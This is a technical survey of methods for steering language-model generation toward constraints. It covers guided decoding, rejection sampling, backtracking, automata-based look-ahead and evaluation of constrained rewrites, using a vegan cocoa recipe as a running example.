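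*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how scoring unfinished text can distort the output, using strings of 0s and 1s that must contain at least one 0. Suppose the strings have three digits and the base model chooses each digit at random. Seven strings are allowed, and correct steering would produce each of them one time in seven. A checker that rejects a prefix only when it can no longer lead to an allowed string does nothing until the model has written "11", when it forces a final 0. The string "110" then appears 25% of the time and each of the other six 12.5% of the time. Every string meets the constraint, but "110" appears too often because the correction happens only at the last digit.

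The best-outcome scorer performed well in practice on rewards with many possible values. With a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model writing summaries, it achieved an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the earlier prefix-trained method. It also scored the whole vocabulary in one pass, which cut model calls per summary from 642 to 107 and the test time from 31 minutes to 5. Rashid and colleagues didn't test it on a constraint that a text either meets or fails.

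### How little an opening reveals

Even a well-trained scorer needs something in the prefix to base its forecast on. Write $\bar a$ for the absence of property $a$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a document beginning with $x$ will have the property are

$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(\bar a \mid x)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(\bar a)} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid a)}{p(x \mid \bar a)}$$

The last factor compares how often documents with and without the property begin this way. For tone, it can move far from 1 within a few words. A review that opens with "What a waste of an evening" is much more likely to be negative than positive, and most of its later sentences will add to that evidence. But vegan and dairy cocoa recipes can both begin by mixing cocoa powder, sugar and salt in a medium pot, and may differ only by a spoonful of cream in the second step.

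Weak evidence causes problems when the true differences between candidate tokens are smaller than the classifier's errors. With exact forecasts it does no harm. If every candidate leads to a vegan recipe equally often, for example, correct steering leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. But suppose 2.0% of recipes with one opening turn out vegan and 2.2% with another. The second should score 10% higher, but a classifier that is 10% too low on one and 10% too high on the other could rank them either way. Telling the two rates apart reliably by having the base model finish each opening would take about 41,000 completions per opening. A trained classifier needs fewer examples because it pools evidence from similar openings, but this helps only if those openings lead to similar recipes.

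Relative error matters here, but a classifier's usual accuracy measures reflect absolute error. If the true probability is 0.02 and the classifier predicts 0.03, the absolute error is only 0.01, but the token gets 50% more weight than it should. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that no efficient method can guarantee useful samples when only the absolute error is limited.

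Neither paper by Rashid and colleagues measures how much evidence the early sentences of a document contain. The closest measurement, covered in a later section, shows that a discriminator's accuracy falls for more distant sentences.

### Small errors over a long text

Rohatgi and colleagues show how errors accumulate using a language with three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The base model generates each with probability one third, and the constraint is that $c$ never appears. If the first $h$ tokens of an $H$-token text avoid $c$, the rest will also avoid it with probability $(2/3)^{H-h}$. This probability is the same whether the latest token was $a$ or $b$, so correct steering produces them equally often.

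Now suppose the classifier's score is 1.1 times too high whenever the latest token is $a$, and otherwise exactly right. The share of $a$ rises from 50% to

$$\frac{1.1}{1.1 + 1} \approx 52.4\%$$

Nobody would notice this in a short text. But the expected surplus of $a$ grows in proportion to the length $n$, while the standard deviation of the count is only $0.5\sqrt{n}$. The surplus is therefore about $0.048\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. The last column of the table gives the chance of correctly guessing from the number of $a$s alone whether a text came from correct or faulty steering.

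| Tokens | Expected number of $a$s, correct | Expected number of $a$s, faulty | Gap in standard deviations | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 166 | 83 | 87 | 0.6 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 4.8 | 99% |

All of these texts meet the constraint, because any text containing $c$ still scores 0. This kind of error can't explain how cream gets into a vegan recipe. It changes how often each permitted text appears.

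Such a drift can still spoil a rewrite, because closeness to the source and coherence depend on the relative probabilities that the base model assigns to different vegan recipes. Suppose the base model assigns a well-adjusted coconut cocoa ten times the probability of a careless one, but the careless version contains twenty more tokens of a kind that the classifier overrates by 10% each. Together, those errors raise the careless version's relative probability by a factor of $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$, which reduces the ratio from ten to one to about three to two.

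The errors can favor different tokens in different places. If the classifier overrated $a$ after some prefixes and $b$ after others, the total number of $a$s might look normal, but the probabilities of individual texts would be just as wrong. Whether a reader would notice depends on whether the errors correlate with a quality the reader cares about, such as richness or clear instructions.

Over an average recipe of about 166 tokens, errors of 10% cause only modest drift. But if the classifier is wrong by a factor of two, such as estimating 0.04 when the true forecast is 0.02, the share of $a$ becomes 67% and the gap reaches 4.3 standard deviations within a single recipe.

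Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors in the scores don't accumulate if each prefix's score equals the average of the scores one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The scores then steer exactly towards some target, though that target may be slightly wrong. The three-token example doesn't meet this condition, because the average one token later is always 1.05 times the true forecast, while the score itself is either 1.1 times the forecast or equal to it. Nothing guarantees that an ordinary classifier trained to predict outcomes will meet the condition.

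### A score that arrives one token late

A classifier's timing can matter more than its accuracy. In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a base model writes 0s and 1s at random, and the target distribution favors 1s, so correct steering would choose 1 about 73% of the time. The classifier computes the value function perfectly except that it always leaves out the newest token, and its scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two.

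All candidates for the next position share the same earlier tokens, so they all get the same score. Steering therefore has no effect, and the model writes 1 only 50% of the time, however long the text. One token later, the score reflects whether the last choice was good, but a method that only moves forward can't use that information.

Something similar could happen with a recipe that must not contain butter, because the token "butter" may be the start of "butternut squash". A classifier that lowered its score only after the next token ruled out "butternut" would be accurate about every recipe that contained butter but would never prevent one, because the word would already be written. The delay could be much longer for a substantive constraint, since it may not be clear until the third step whether the first used the right amount of liquid.

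Some properties are hard to score at most positions and easy at a few. Rohatgi and colleagues tested an artificial one based on parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Parity is known to be hard for neural networks to learn, and changing any single digit reverses the answer. At certain positions, however, the latest answer appears in the text. A method that could return to earlier tokens found acceptable strings faster than one that only moved forward, and its advantage grew with the length of the string.

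### Writing whole drafts and rejecting failures

Rejection sampling does not use prefix scores. It checks only finished documents, and those that pass keep their relative probabilities under the base model.

The amount of computation depends on how often a draft passes. If one in 10,000 does, the model has to write 10,000 drafts on average, or about 1.7 million tokens for recipes of average length. The largest GPT-2 would need more than a day at the speed that Krause and colleagues measured. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.69 milliseconds per token for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that writes sixteen texts at a time on a modern graphics processor. At that rate, the drafts would take about 47 minutes, which is long for one cocoa recipe but feasible.

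Faster hardware can't keep up if the pass rate shrinks with every additional requirement. Botta and colleagues illustrate this with a base model that writes random binary digits and a constraint that all $D$ of them be 0. Rejection sampling needs $2^D D$ calls to the model on average. A method that checks each digit as it appears and redraws it if it is wrong needs $2D$. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

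No general method can avoid this computation using only a check on finished texts. Botta and colleagues prove that generating a text that meets a constraint can be computationally intractable even when checking one is easy. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose numbers from a given set that add up to a target. Writing a recipe that contains exactly 600 calories is the same kind of problem. It is easy to add up the calories in a finished recipe, but hard to tell from the first ingredient whether the total will be right.

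Of the approaches to the length problem, rejection is the easiest to apply to a substantive constraint, because the check can be anything from a word list to a person tasting the result. The best-of-ten results on dialogue and UltraFeedback responses also concern open-ended text. Best-of-ten is a limited version of rejection sampling that stops after ten drafts, whether or not any of them is good enough.

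### Erasing and rewriting

A compromise is to keep scoring prefixes but allow the software to erase tokens when the scores turn out to have been too high. Rohatgi and colleagues call their version VGB. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree in which each prefix leads to the prefixes one token longer, and it moves through the tree at random. Write $\hat V$ for the classifier's estimate of the value function. At each step, the software does the following:

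1. With probability one half, it stays where it is, which the mathematical analysis requires.
2. Otherwise, it gives each possible next token $y$ the weight $p(y \mid x)\,\hat V(x, y)$, exactly as in ordinary guided decoding.
3. It gives the option of erasing the latest token the weight $\hat V(x)$.
4. It chooses among these options in proportion to their weights.

If the scores are perfectly consistent, the weights of all the next tokens add up to $\hat V(x)$, and the software is as likely to erase the last token as to add another. But suppose "water" has a score of 0.30 and the tokens that could follow it have a weighted average of only 0.05. The software then erases "water" with probability $0.30/(0.30+0.05)$, or 86%. Low scores for later tokens can therefore lead it to undo a mistake that the earlier score didn't prevent.

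Errors along the way also stop affecting the final distribution. To see why, give the link between each prefix $x$ and the prefix one token shorter the weight

$$w(x) = p(x)\,\hat V(x)$$

The four steps amount to a random walk that follows links in proportion to these weights. In the long run, the walk visits each point in the tree in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished document has only one link, because nothing can follow it. If the software uses an exact check for finished documents, that link's weight is the document's base probability times its true score, which is what correct steering requires. The intermediate scores affect only how long the walk takes.

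The walk can also take a long time. If no score is wrong by more than a fixed factor, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the document's length $H$. Because the walk may stop at an unfinished document, the software has to repeat it, and the total grows with $H^3$. A modification reduces this to $H^2$. For a recipe of 166 tokens, $H^2$ is about 28,000 and $H^3$ about 4.6 million. These figures leave out constants, but they suggest that plain rejection could be competitive with the basic version of VGB on short documents. On long ones, VGB should be much faster, because the computation rejection needs can grow exponentially with length.

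The guarantee weakens if the errors are small only on average, a more realistic assumption for a trained classifier. The number of steps then grows with $H^5$, and the result ensures only that most of the texts that correct steering would produce have a reasonable chance of appearing. Without an exact final check, VGB can't reach the correct distribution, though it still keeps errors from growing with length.

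Rohatgi and colleagues saved time in their experiments by stopping at the first finished document, which their proofs don't cover. In the three-token language, with a trained classifier, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution than forward-only steering, and the difference grew with length. When a 500-million-parameter Qwen model wrote Python tests, VGB matched the correct range of test lengths better (an error of 70 compared with 92) but did no better on variety. On 32-token sentences without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's output more coherent. Most of these benefits required extra computation.

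Botta and colleagues use a simpler rule. When a classifier rejects the text so far, the software erases the last $B$ tokens, replaces them with the base model's most probable choices, and continues. It can do this only a limited number of times per text. They tested this on strings of 32 brackets that had to open and close in the right order, starting from prefixes where a small language model had gone wrong.

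| Tokens erased | Accuracy with one forced erasure | Accuracy with up to four erasures, triggered by a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% | – |
| 2 | 43.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% | 76.2% |
| 6 | – | 92.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% | – |

Erasing one token hardly helped, because the text had usually become unlike anything in the model's training data earlier than that. The classifier had only a single layer and was trained on 792 strings. On 10,000 new prompts, it reduced errors from 462 to 200 with ordinary sampling, and from 240 to 179 when the software already excluded the least likely tokens.

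The gains were also smaller on a more practical task, writing tests for a Python function with the seven-billion-parameter CodeLlama. Four-token erasures raised the share of requested tests that were both correct and distinct from 66.0% to 71.4%. Replacing the trained classifier with a perfect checker raised the share only to 71.9%, so inaccurate scores were no longer the main limitation. Choosing the best of eight candidates for each line reduced the share to 55.9%.

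Erasing ten tokens at a time gave 62.2%, which Botta and colleagues attribute to an imperfect model having more chances to make new mistakes. However, the paper lists this figure under two sampling settings. Under one, it is worse than no erasing, but under the other it is close to the result for erasing four tokens (63.9%) and well above no erasing (50.4%).

Both groups tested backtracking only on formal constraints, which a program can check. A mistake in a recipe may also lie much further back than eight tokens. If the third step calls for a rich liquid and the first used water, the software would have to erase most of the recipe. It would do so only if the classifier's score fell when the problem appeared, and a vegan classifier's score would not fall.

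### Looking ahead with automata

Software can work out exactly which prefixes still have a valid ending when the constraint is written as a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for how each token moves the text from one state to another. The text is valid if it ends in one of the states marked as successful. An automaton for a list of banned words needs one state for "no banned word so far", another for "banned word used", and a few more to track words that span several tokens.

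The common method, locally constrained decoding, blocks any token after which no valid ending of any length exists. It may intervene very late. If a model has written "whisk in the heavy", blocking "cream" doesn't remove "heavy", and the model has to complete the phrase with the next most likely option. In a data format with nested brackets, the method also lets a model keep adding opening brackets, since each one is legal by itself, and the model may reach the length limit before closing them.

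Dang and colleagues fix the second problem by working backwards from the end. For every state, the software calculates whether a successful ending is reachable in exactly the number of tokens that remain. While the model writes, the software blocks every token that leads to a state without such an ending. This guarantees a valid text within the limit, but it treats a barely possible ending the same as a likely one.

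*Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model and uses it to estimate how likely the valid endings are. A hidden Markov model generates text by moving between unobserved states according to fixed probabilities, so it is simple enough to combine with an automaton that recognizes valid endings.

They tested these methods with Llama 3.1 on function calls, which are structured requests from a language model to other software. Each method wrote several drafts in parallel and repeatedly replaced unpromising drafts with copies of better ones. This procedure is called sequential Monte Carlo. The table gives the share of valid calls for one of the two formats, using sixteen drafts.

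| Method | Valid function calls | Time per token, relative to unconstrained writing |
|---|---|---|
| Local blocking | 95.4% | 1.08 |
| Exact look-ahead | 100% | 1.10 |
| With a hidden Markov model of 1,024 to 16,384 states | 100% | 3.11 to 10.2 |

Exact look-ahead therefore adds almost no time. The hidden Markov model is slower and took two to five hours to prepare on a graphics processor. It had a small effect on whether the calls were correct as well as valid. With sixteen drafts, accuracy rose from 69.7% under local blocking to 71.6% with the largest hidden Markov model. On database queries, the hidden Markov model raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight drafts but lowered it from 59.8% to 56.2% with only one.

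In the third test, GPT-2 Large had to write a sentence containing given keywords. With the same number of drafts, the look-ahead forecasts brought the output closer to human-written sentences. The output is ordinary prose, but the constraint is still formal, since a program can check it just by looking for the keywords.

A ban on animal products would suit this approach well. Local blocking would be enough to keep listed words out of the recipe, and a good hidden Markov model could add the forecast that blocking lacks, such as the risk that cream will follow water. It is uncertain whether the model would retain that connection across several steps, because the texts in these tests had at most 128 tokens.

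The remaining requirements of a vegan rewrite are much harder to express as an automaton. To check that the heating time suits the liquid, someone would have to list the acceptable times for each liquid, and the automaton would have to track which liquid the recipe used. Tracking which of nine ingredients are present would mean distinguishing 512 combinations, even without quantities or cooking times. Dang and colleagues reduce the number of states by allowing an automaton to follow several paths at once, which cut one set of rules for database queries from 57,263 states to 7,999. This makes a known set of rules easier to apply, but someone still has to know the rules for replacing milk in a cocoa recipe and write them down.

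## When the classifier's score rises and the constraint is still not met

Steering can raise a classifier's score without making more texts meet the constraint. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) reports this for constraints written as automata, which a program can check exactly to determine which texts failed.

### A higher score and almost no valid texts

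Kim and colleagues steered PLAID, a diffusion language model. It doesn't write from left to right. It starts with random numbers for all 64 token positions and removes noise from the whole text over hundreds of steps. To steer it with a classifier, the software adds a term to every step:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t) + \gamma\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(a \mid x_t) + \text{noise}$$

Here $x_t$ is the current noisy text, $\mu(x_t)$ is the model's own estimate of a slightly less noisy version, $\sigma_t^2$ is the noise level and $\gamma$ is the steering strength. As in PPLM, the gradient steers generation toward a higher classifier score.

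The test used 180 constraints. Seventy required JSON, a format for structured data, with particular fields. The other 110 required word patterns, such as a given word in third place or exactly two words between two given words. Kim and colleagues trained three classifiers, which differed in how much of the model's internal state they received. The training data favored the classifiers. It covered exactly the constraints in the test, with 512 valid examples of each at the right length, and its invalid examples included near misses. The best classifier ranked a valid example above an invalid one 81% of the time.

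Steering raised that classifier's average score from 0.4 to 0.6, but hardly any of the texts were valid.

| Source of the gradient | Valid JSON | Valid word patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with full access to the model's state | 0% | 2.27% |
| Classifier with the noisy text only | 0% | 1.45% |
| Classifier with the model's processed version of the noisy text | 0% | 0.14% |
| Exact probability from the automaton | 68.4% | 92.9% |

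For the last row, Kim and colleagues replaced the classifier with a calculation. At each step, PLAID gives separate token probabilities for every position, and they add up the probabilities of all the sequences that the automaton accepts. In their example, the automaton accepts only "cat" and "cut". If "c" has probability 0.7 in the first position, "a" 0.3 and "u" 0.5 in the second, and "t" 0.5 in the third, the chance of an accepted word is $0.7 \times (0.3 + 0.5) \times 0.5 = 0.28$. The base model and steering strength were the same in all four rows, so the gradient method could steer PLAID and the problem was the learned scores.

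Part of the explanation may be that valid texts are rare. The classifiers were trained on equal numbers of valid and invalid examples. If their scores were accurate for that mixture, a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 would multiply the odds of validity by only 2.25. If one text in 1,000 was valid before, about two in 1,000 would be valid afterwards. Following the gradient may also have raised the score without repairing the text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

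It also concerns only formal syntax, where one missing bracket makes a text invalid. A spoonful of cream likewise stops a recipe from being vegan, but a classifier can recognize cream much more easily than a misplaced bracket.

### A code that satisfied the classifier

Bing and Shao found an even clearer mismatch when they worked backwards from a classifier to a control code. In their system, an encoder turns a restaurant review into a list of numbers, 32 for each of four properties. A classifier predicts each property from its 32 numbers, and a language model learns to reproduce the review using the whole list as its control code. There is no review to encode when generating a new one, so the system finds a code by inversion, which adjusts the numbers over 50 steps until the classifier gives the requested properties a high probability.

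The adjustment succeeded, and the training measurements looked healthy to the end. Yet across four language models, the generated texts had only 41.5% to 46.9% of the requested properties. Random guessing would average 42.5%, because three of the properties had two options and one had five. One sample, which was supposed to be a negative review of a bar, consisted almost entirely of the words "class" and "kids" repeated. Claude graded 20 samples and rated none of them a fluent review.

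The inversion procedure did not constrain the code to stay close to the codes the language model was trained on. Bing and Shao found that inverted codes were three to seven times as far from the training codes as codes that worked. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, an inverted code changed the internal states about 40 times as strongly as the code of a real review.

A penalty for leaving the familiar region raised accuracy to about 57% for the smallest GPT-2 and 53% for Llama, which supports this explanation. Bing and Shao trained a small network to produce codes directly from the requested properties, and it did better, with 68% and 82% on the same combinations.

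These results apply to one kind of system and to inversion without any safeguard. They don't explain PPLM's poor performance on recipes, because PPLM already penalizes departures from the base model's predictions. The texts were also short reviews, and Bing and Shao say they did not test long-form writing.

Classifiers with no part in the steering can also be misled. In one test, the only combination of properties requested was a negative review of an American restaurant, in the present tense and in the style the benchmark labels male. The inverted codes scored 64% on the benchmark's official classifiers, although the text was gibberish with an average perplexity of 1,181. Those classifiers tend to label garbled text "negative", "male" and "present", which happened to be three of the four requested properties. Across the other 39 combinations, the score was 41%.

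In a separate sentiment test on the same kind of inverted-code text, the labels from two outside classifiers matched the requested sentiment 50.0% and 91.6% of the time. Bing and Shao attribute the higher score to the classifier's tendency to label garbled text positive. This can't be the whole explanation, since that classifier also labelled 83% of the text requested as negative correctly. The garbled text may have kept some emotionally loaded words.

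### Classifiers on unfamiliar text

A classifier can mislabel even fluent text if the text differs from its training data. In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a toxicity classifier on comments from a news platform and applied it to text written by GPT-3. They prompted GPT-3 with either sentences from the web or a template that asked for an offensive or controversial statement by someone of a given profession in a heated conversation.

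Zheng and colleagues compared the trained classifier's labels with those of human annotators using F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the toxic texts and flags few others. F1 was 0.54 for the web prompts and 0.16 for the template, though these values aren't strictly comparable because F1 depends partly on how common toxic texts are. The classifier's confidence was also less accurate on the template texts, with an average error of 0.31 compared with 0.10 for the web prompts. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, also agreed less with the annotators on the template texts, scoring 0.15 compared with 0.36 for the web prompts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

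A classifier can go wrong by relying on a cue that merely accompanies the property in its training data. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3 add grammatical mistakes to toxic comments in the training data and to harmless ones in the test data. They also reversed a quarter of the labels, which made the wording less informative relative to the mistakes. The resulting classifier was right less than 10% of the time. The example is deliberately extreme, but a vegan classifier could similarly learn to rely on mentions of tofu or health advice. Steering could then raise its score by adding tofu to a recipe that still contained cream.

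The researchers also tried training methods that compare several groups of texts to discard cues that hold in only some of them. These methods did not significantly improve results on the GPT-3 texts when the researchers chose the settings from the training data alone. When they used labelled samples of the GPT-3 texts to choose the settings, one method clearly helped on the template prompts. Anyone relying on a classifier therefore needs some hand-labelled examples of the text it will classify.

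The study used classifiers only to filter finished texts, so GPT-3 wrote without any pressure to score well. Guided decoding adds that pressure.

### Why the steering classifier can't be the judge

Suppose a classifier's score is $s = q + e$, where $q$ is how well a text really meets the constraint and $e$ is the classifier's error. A method that favors high scores favors both high $q$ and high $e$. If the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected quality of a text with score $s$ is

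$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\; s$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are their variances. With equal variances, a text that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The steering classifier reports the full 2 points, while a judge with unrelated errors reports 1 on average. If the judge's errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5 with the steering classifier's, it reports 1.5. A second network trained on the same examples is therefore likely to be only partly independent.

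This calculation covers picking high-scoring texts from those a model would write anyway. Following a gradient can be worse because it can lead to texts the model would never have written, as happened with the inverted codes.

In Chai and colleagues' search advertisements, the classifier that had filtered the training data measured about twice the improvement that human judges found. An evaluator should have no role in steering the text, choosing between drafts, filtering training data or setting the steering strength.

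### Twelve systems under the same conditions

Researchers usually evaluate each new method with a different classifier and different prompts. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) instead ran 12 systems under shared conditions, using each system's own code and published settings, four sets of prompts and three random seeds. For sentiment and topic, they averaged the results of three existing classifiers.

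The table shows the share of texts with the requested property. The two prompted models received a plain instruction without examples. The last column shows the share of texts with both the right sentiment and the right topic, each decided by a majority of the three classifiers.

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 51.9% |
| CTRL | – | 40.6% | – |
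| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | – |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – | – |
| Falcon 40B, prompted | 79.8% | 45.9% | 29.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 90.7% | 55.6% | 48.4% |

Lorandi and Belz could compare only six of the systems with their original results, because many of the original test sets were unavailable or poorly described. Five of the eight scores were lower than first reported. DExperts' score on neutral prompts fell the most, from 95.4% to 50.5%. PPLM's sentiment score rose slightly, from 78.8% to 82.2%. The correlation between the old and new scores was 0.31, which is not statistically significant with so few pairs.

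DExperts would score 50% on a choice between positive and negative even if its steering had no effect. Lorandi and Belz treated each system's code as a black box, so a fault in running it is as plausible an explanation for the score as a flaw in the method.

The topic scores aren't fully comparable either. CTRL had no code for world news, and its "Fitness" code was used for sport. PPLM had suitable word lists only for science and technology, the topic on which all the systems did best, so PPLM's 72.1% probably reflects an easier test than GeDi's 84.0%.

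Scores varied considerably between classifiers. All three topic classifiers labelled 94% to 95% of human-written news articles correctly, yet their scores for PPLM's texts ranged from 65.9% to 81.9%. GeDi's sentiment score was 95.0% and 97.6% from the two classifiers trained on film reviews, but 81.0% from one trained on Yelp reviews. GeDi's guide was also trained on film reviews, which may have raised the first two scores. But the Yelp classifier missed 27% of positive reviews in a separate check, which could have lowered the third. Averaging scores from several classifiers makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it can't remove an error they share.

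The study used only automatic measures. It covered sentiment, topic and keywords in free text, so none of the systems had to preserve a source document. The two prompted models date from 2023. A later section compares steering with prompting.

### How to check a batch of rewrites

For vegan versions of existing recipes, a check could proceed as follows.

1. Generate an unsteered baseline. Give the base model the same prompt, including the source recipe and any mention of the diet, and allow it the same number of drafts and the same filters. In Hegel and colleagues' experiment, only the comparison with an unsteered model revealed that PPLM had not improved adherence.

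2. Choose an independent judge and test it. A person should label a sample of the actual outputs, both steered and unsteered, without knowing which is which. The sample should include garbled texts and recipes with a forbidden ingredient hidden in a late step. If the judge often disagrees with the person, its scores for the full batch mean little. When the steering supports several diets, the test should request all of them, so that a judge with a favorite answer can't produce a high score by luck.

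3. Count adherence per document. A recipe passes only if every ingredient and every step does. If 100 recipes all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

4. Measure closeness to the source, and have someone read what changed. The scores need reference points, such as the unsteered rewrites, an unrelated recipe for the same dish and, if possible, a cook's careful edit. Differences that the diet required should not count against a rewrite.

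5. Check coherence across sentences. Follow each ingredient from the list through the steps, and check that quantities, times and temperatures suit the new ingredients. For everything the rewrite removed, ask what it contributed and whether anything now does that job. This is the check that cocoa made with water would fail.

6. Count the documents that pass all three checks, and compare this share with the baseline's.

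A success rate can fall dramatically when a text must meet every constraint to count. When Lorandi and Belz asked PPLM for a sentiment and a topic together, the two success rates averaged 73.2%, but only 51.9% of the texts had both. Given four required keywords, a system called BOLT included at least one in 99% of its texts but all four in only 26.7%.

Automatic fluency scores help to catch gibberish, but they can't replace the fifth step. Kim and colleagues also tested LLaDA, a larger diffusion model, with a method that blocks invalid tokens. Nearly all of its texts matched the required word patterns, but Claude rated their fluency at about 4 out of 100. Perplexity is less reliable because it can give endless repetition a good score, as it did in Yang and Klein's topic test. Neither measure would detect a heating time that was wrong for coconut milk.

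The final comparison should use the same source recipes for the steered and unsteered versions, because some recipes are much easier to convert than others. Suppose 40 of 100 unsteered rewrites pass all the checks and 46 steered ones do, with steering fixing 16 recipes and spoiling 10. Only those 26 recipes distinguish the two methods. If steering made no difference to the pass rate, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in three, so the six extra passes would be weak evidence that steering had helped.

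## Breaking a document-wide constraint into sentence-level ones

A classifier can predict how the current sentence will end much more easily than how a whole recipe will turn out. This suggests keeping classifiers and control codes but giving each sentence its own target. The targets have to differ from sentence to sentence and fit together, because the steps of a recipe depend on one another, so labelling every sentence "vegan" would not be enough. A person or a system has to choose these targets.

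### A role for every sentence

Spangher, Hua and colleagues (2022) tried this on news articles in *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation*. They used eight discourse roles, which describe what a sentence does in an article, such as reporting the main event, giving a consequence or stating an expectation. The system received a headline and the sequence of roles from a real article, and had to write an article whose sentences followed that sequence.

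Write $c_k$ for the role of sentence $k$, $S$ for the number of sentences, $x$ for the prefix and $y$ for a candidate next token. The steering identity becomes

$$p(y \mid x, c_{1:S}) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\; p(c_{1:S} \mid x, y)$$

Spangher and colleagues trained a discriminator, a classifier that predicts roles, to estimate the last term in three versions:

- With the current role only, the term is $p(c_k \mid x, y)$.
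- With past roles as well, it is the product of $p(c_j \mid x, y, c_{1:j-1})$ over all sentences up to and including $k$.
- With all roles, the product also covers the sentences still to come.

In practice the products covered at most three sentences before and after the current one. The roles of past sentences still affect the choice of token, even though those sentences are finished, because the discriminator predicts neighbouring roles from the current sentence. A candidate token therefore gains weight if it suits a sentence that follows, say, two sentences about the main event.

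They applied these scores in two ways. One multiplies the base model's probabilities for its 200 most likely tokens by the scores, as FUDGE does, and the other uses them to alter the model's hidden states, as PPLM does. For comparison, they also fine-tuned GPT-2 on articles with the roles written in the prompt, which amounts to using control codes. The table shows the share of sentences that had the requested role, before and after an editing step described below.

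| Method | Current role only | Past roles too | All roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying probabilities | 44.4% → 64.4% | 64.4% → 88.9% | 66.7% → 68.9% |
| Altering hidden states | 28.9% → 42.2% | 44.4% → 60.0% | 55.6% → 68.9% |
| Codes in the prompt | 22.2% → 51.1% | 20.0% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 64.4% |

Plain GPT-2, which received only the headline, matched the requested roles in 20.0% of sentences before editing. Human-written articles matched in 93.3%.

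Both classifier methods improved considerably when they used past roles. Future roles added little to the better method, perhaps because the discriminator, whose F1 score was 0.65 for the current sentence and fell quickly for more distant ones, could hardly predict them. This is the closest available measurement of how poorly one part of a document predicts another, though it concerns roles in news articles, not ingredients.

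Spangher and colleagues tested each setting on only ten documents. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/45, so each may rest on as few as 45 judgments. If so, 64.4% and 66.7% differ by a single sentence, and the margin of error on either figure is about 14 percentage points. The two annotators also saw the requested role and only had to say whether it fitted, which probably made them more lenient than if they had assigned the roles themselves.

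The best figure is 88.9% of sentences with the right role. If errors are independent, only about 35% of nine-sentence articles would have every role right.

The study also bears on the earlier question of whether FUDGE owes its success to training its classifier on prefixes. Spangher and colleagues found a negligible difference on automatic measures between training on prefixes and training on complete texts. Prefix training may matter less here because, for the current role, the classifier has to predict only as far as the end of a sentence.

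### Repairing each sentence afterwards

Editing begins when the model finishes a sentence. The software uses the discriminator's gradient to find the words that most affect the score for the requested role, removes them, and uses a second language model, T5, to generate replacements. It repeats this until the score has risen, and chooses among ten candidates using both the score and the perplexity of the article so far. It doesn't change names or adjectives, so that the subject matter stays intact.

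Editing raised plain GPT-2 from 20.0% to 64.4%, the same score as the better steering method with past roles and no editing. A system can therefore achieve much of this control without steering the model while it writes. However, the edited GPT-2 articles were less coherent, with ratings falling from 4.7 to 4.3 out of 5 for logical flow and from 4.6 to 4.2 for staying on topic.

Some edits met the target by changing the facts. To turn a sentence into an expectation, the software replaced a statement that Volvo's shares had dropped in the first quarter with a prediction that they would close lower. Another edit changed shares sold "in all of 2015" to shares traded "in all of China". T5 receives only the sentence it is repairing, so it can't adjust other sentences that depend on the original claim. Only the perplexity check uses the rest of the article, and perplexity detects contradictions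 poorly.

An article's sentences can also fill the right discourse roles while covering the wrong subject. In one sample, the headline is about a Belarusian food retailer preparing to sell shares abroad, but the article opens with a company in Finland that plans to list a grocery chain in the United States. The opening sentence works as a main event, but not the one in the headline. Discourse roles constrain an article's structure, so success with them doesn't show that sentence-level targets can control its substance.

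### Stages of a recipe

Liu, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Recipe Generation with Content Planning*, applied a similar method to recipes and also had a model write the plan. They sorted recipe steps into seven stages by main verb. For example, "peel" indicates pre-processing, "combine" indicates mixing and "boil" indicates cooking. Given a title and a list of ingredients, a fine-tuned BART model predicts the sequence of stages. A small classifier trained on partial steps then steers GPT-2 through that sequence by rescoring its five most likely next tokens.

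The plan improved the recipes as a whole but gave weak control over individual steps. Judges thought 88% of the planned recipes could reproduce the dish in the title, compared with 68% for a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same recipes without a plan. Only 40.6% of the steps matched the planned stage, against 24% for the unplanned model. The match was no better, at 39.2%, when the system was given the real recipe's stages instead of predicted ones. The stage-match figures are rough, because the verb rules that graded the output agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time.

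The stages would not help choose a substitute for the milk in the cocoa. An instruction to mix cocoa powder with a liquid is "mixing" whether the liquid is milk, coconut milk or water. The ingredients come from the user's list, so somebody would have to make that list vegan first.

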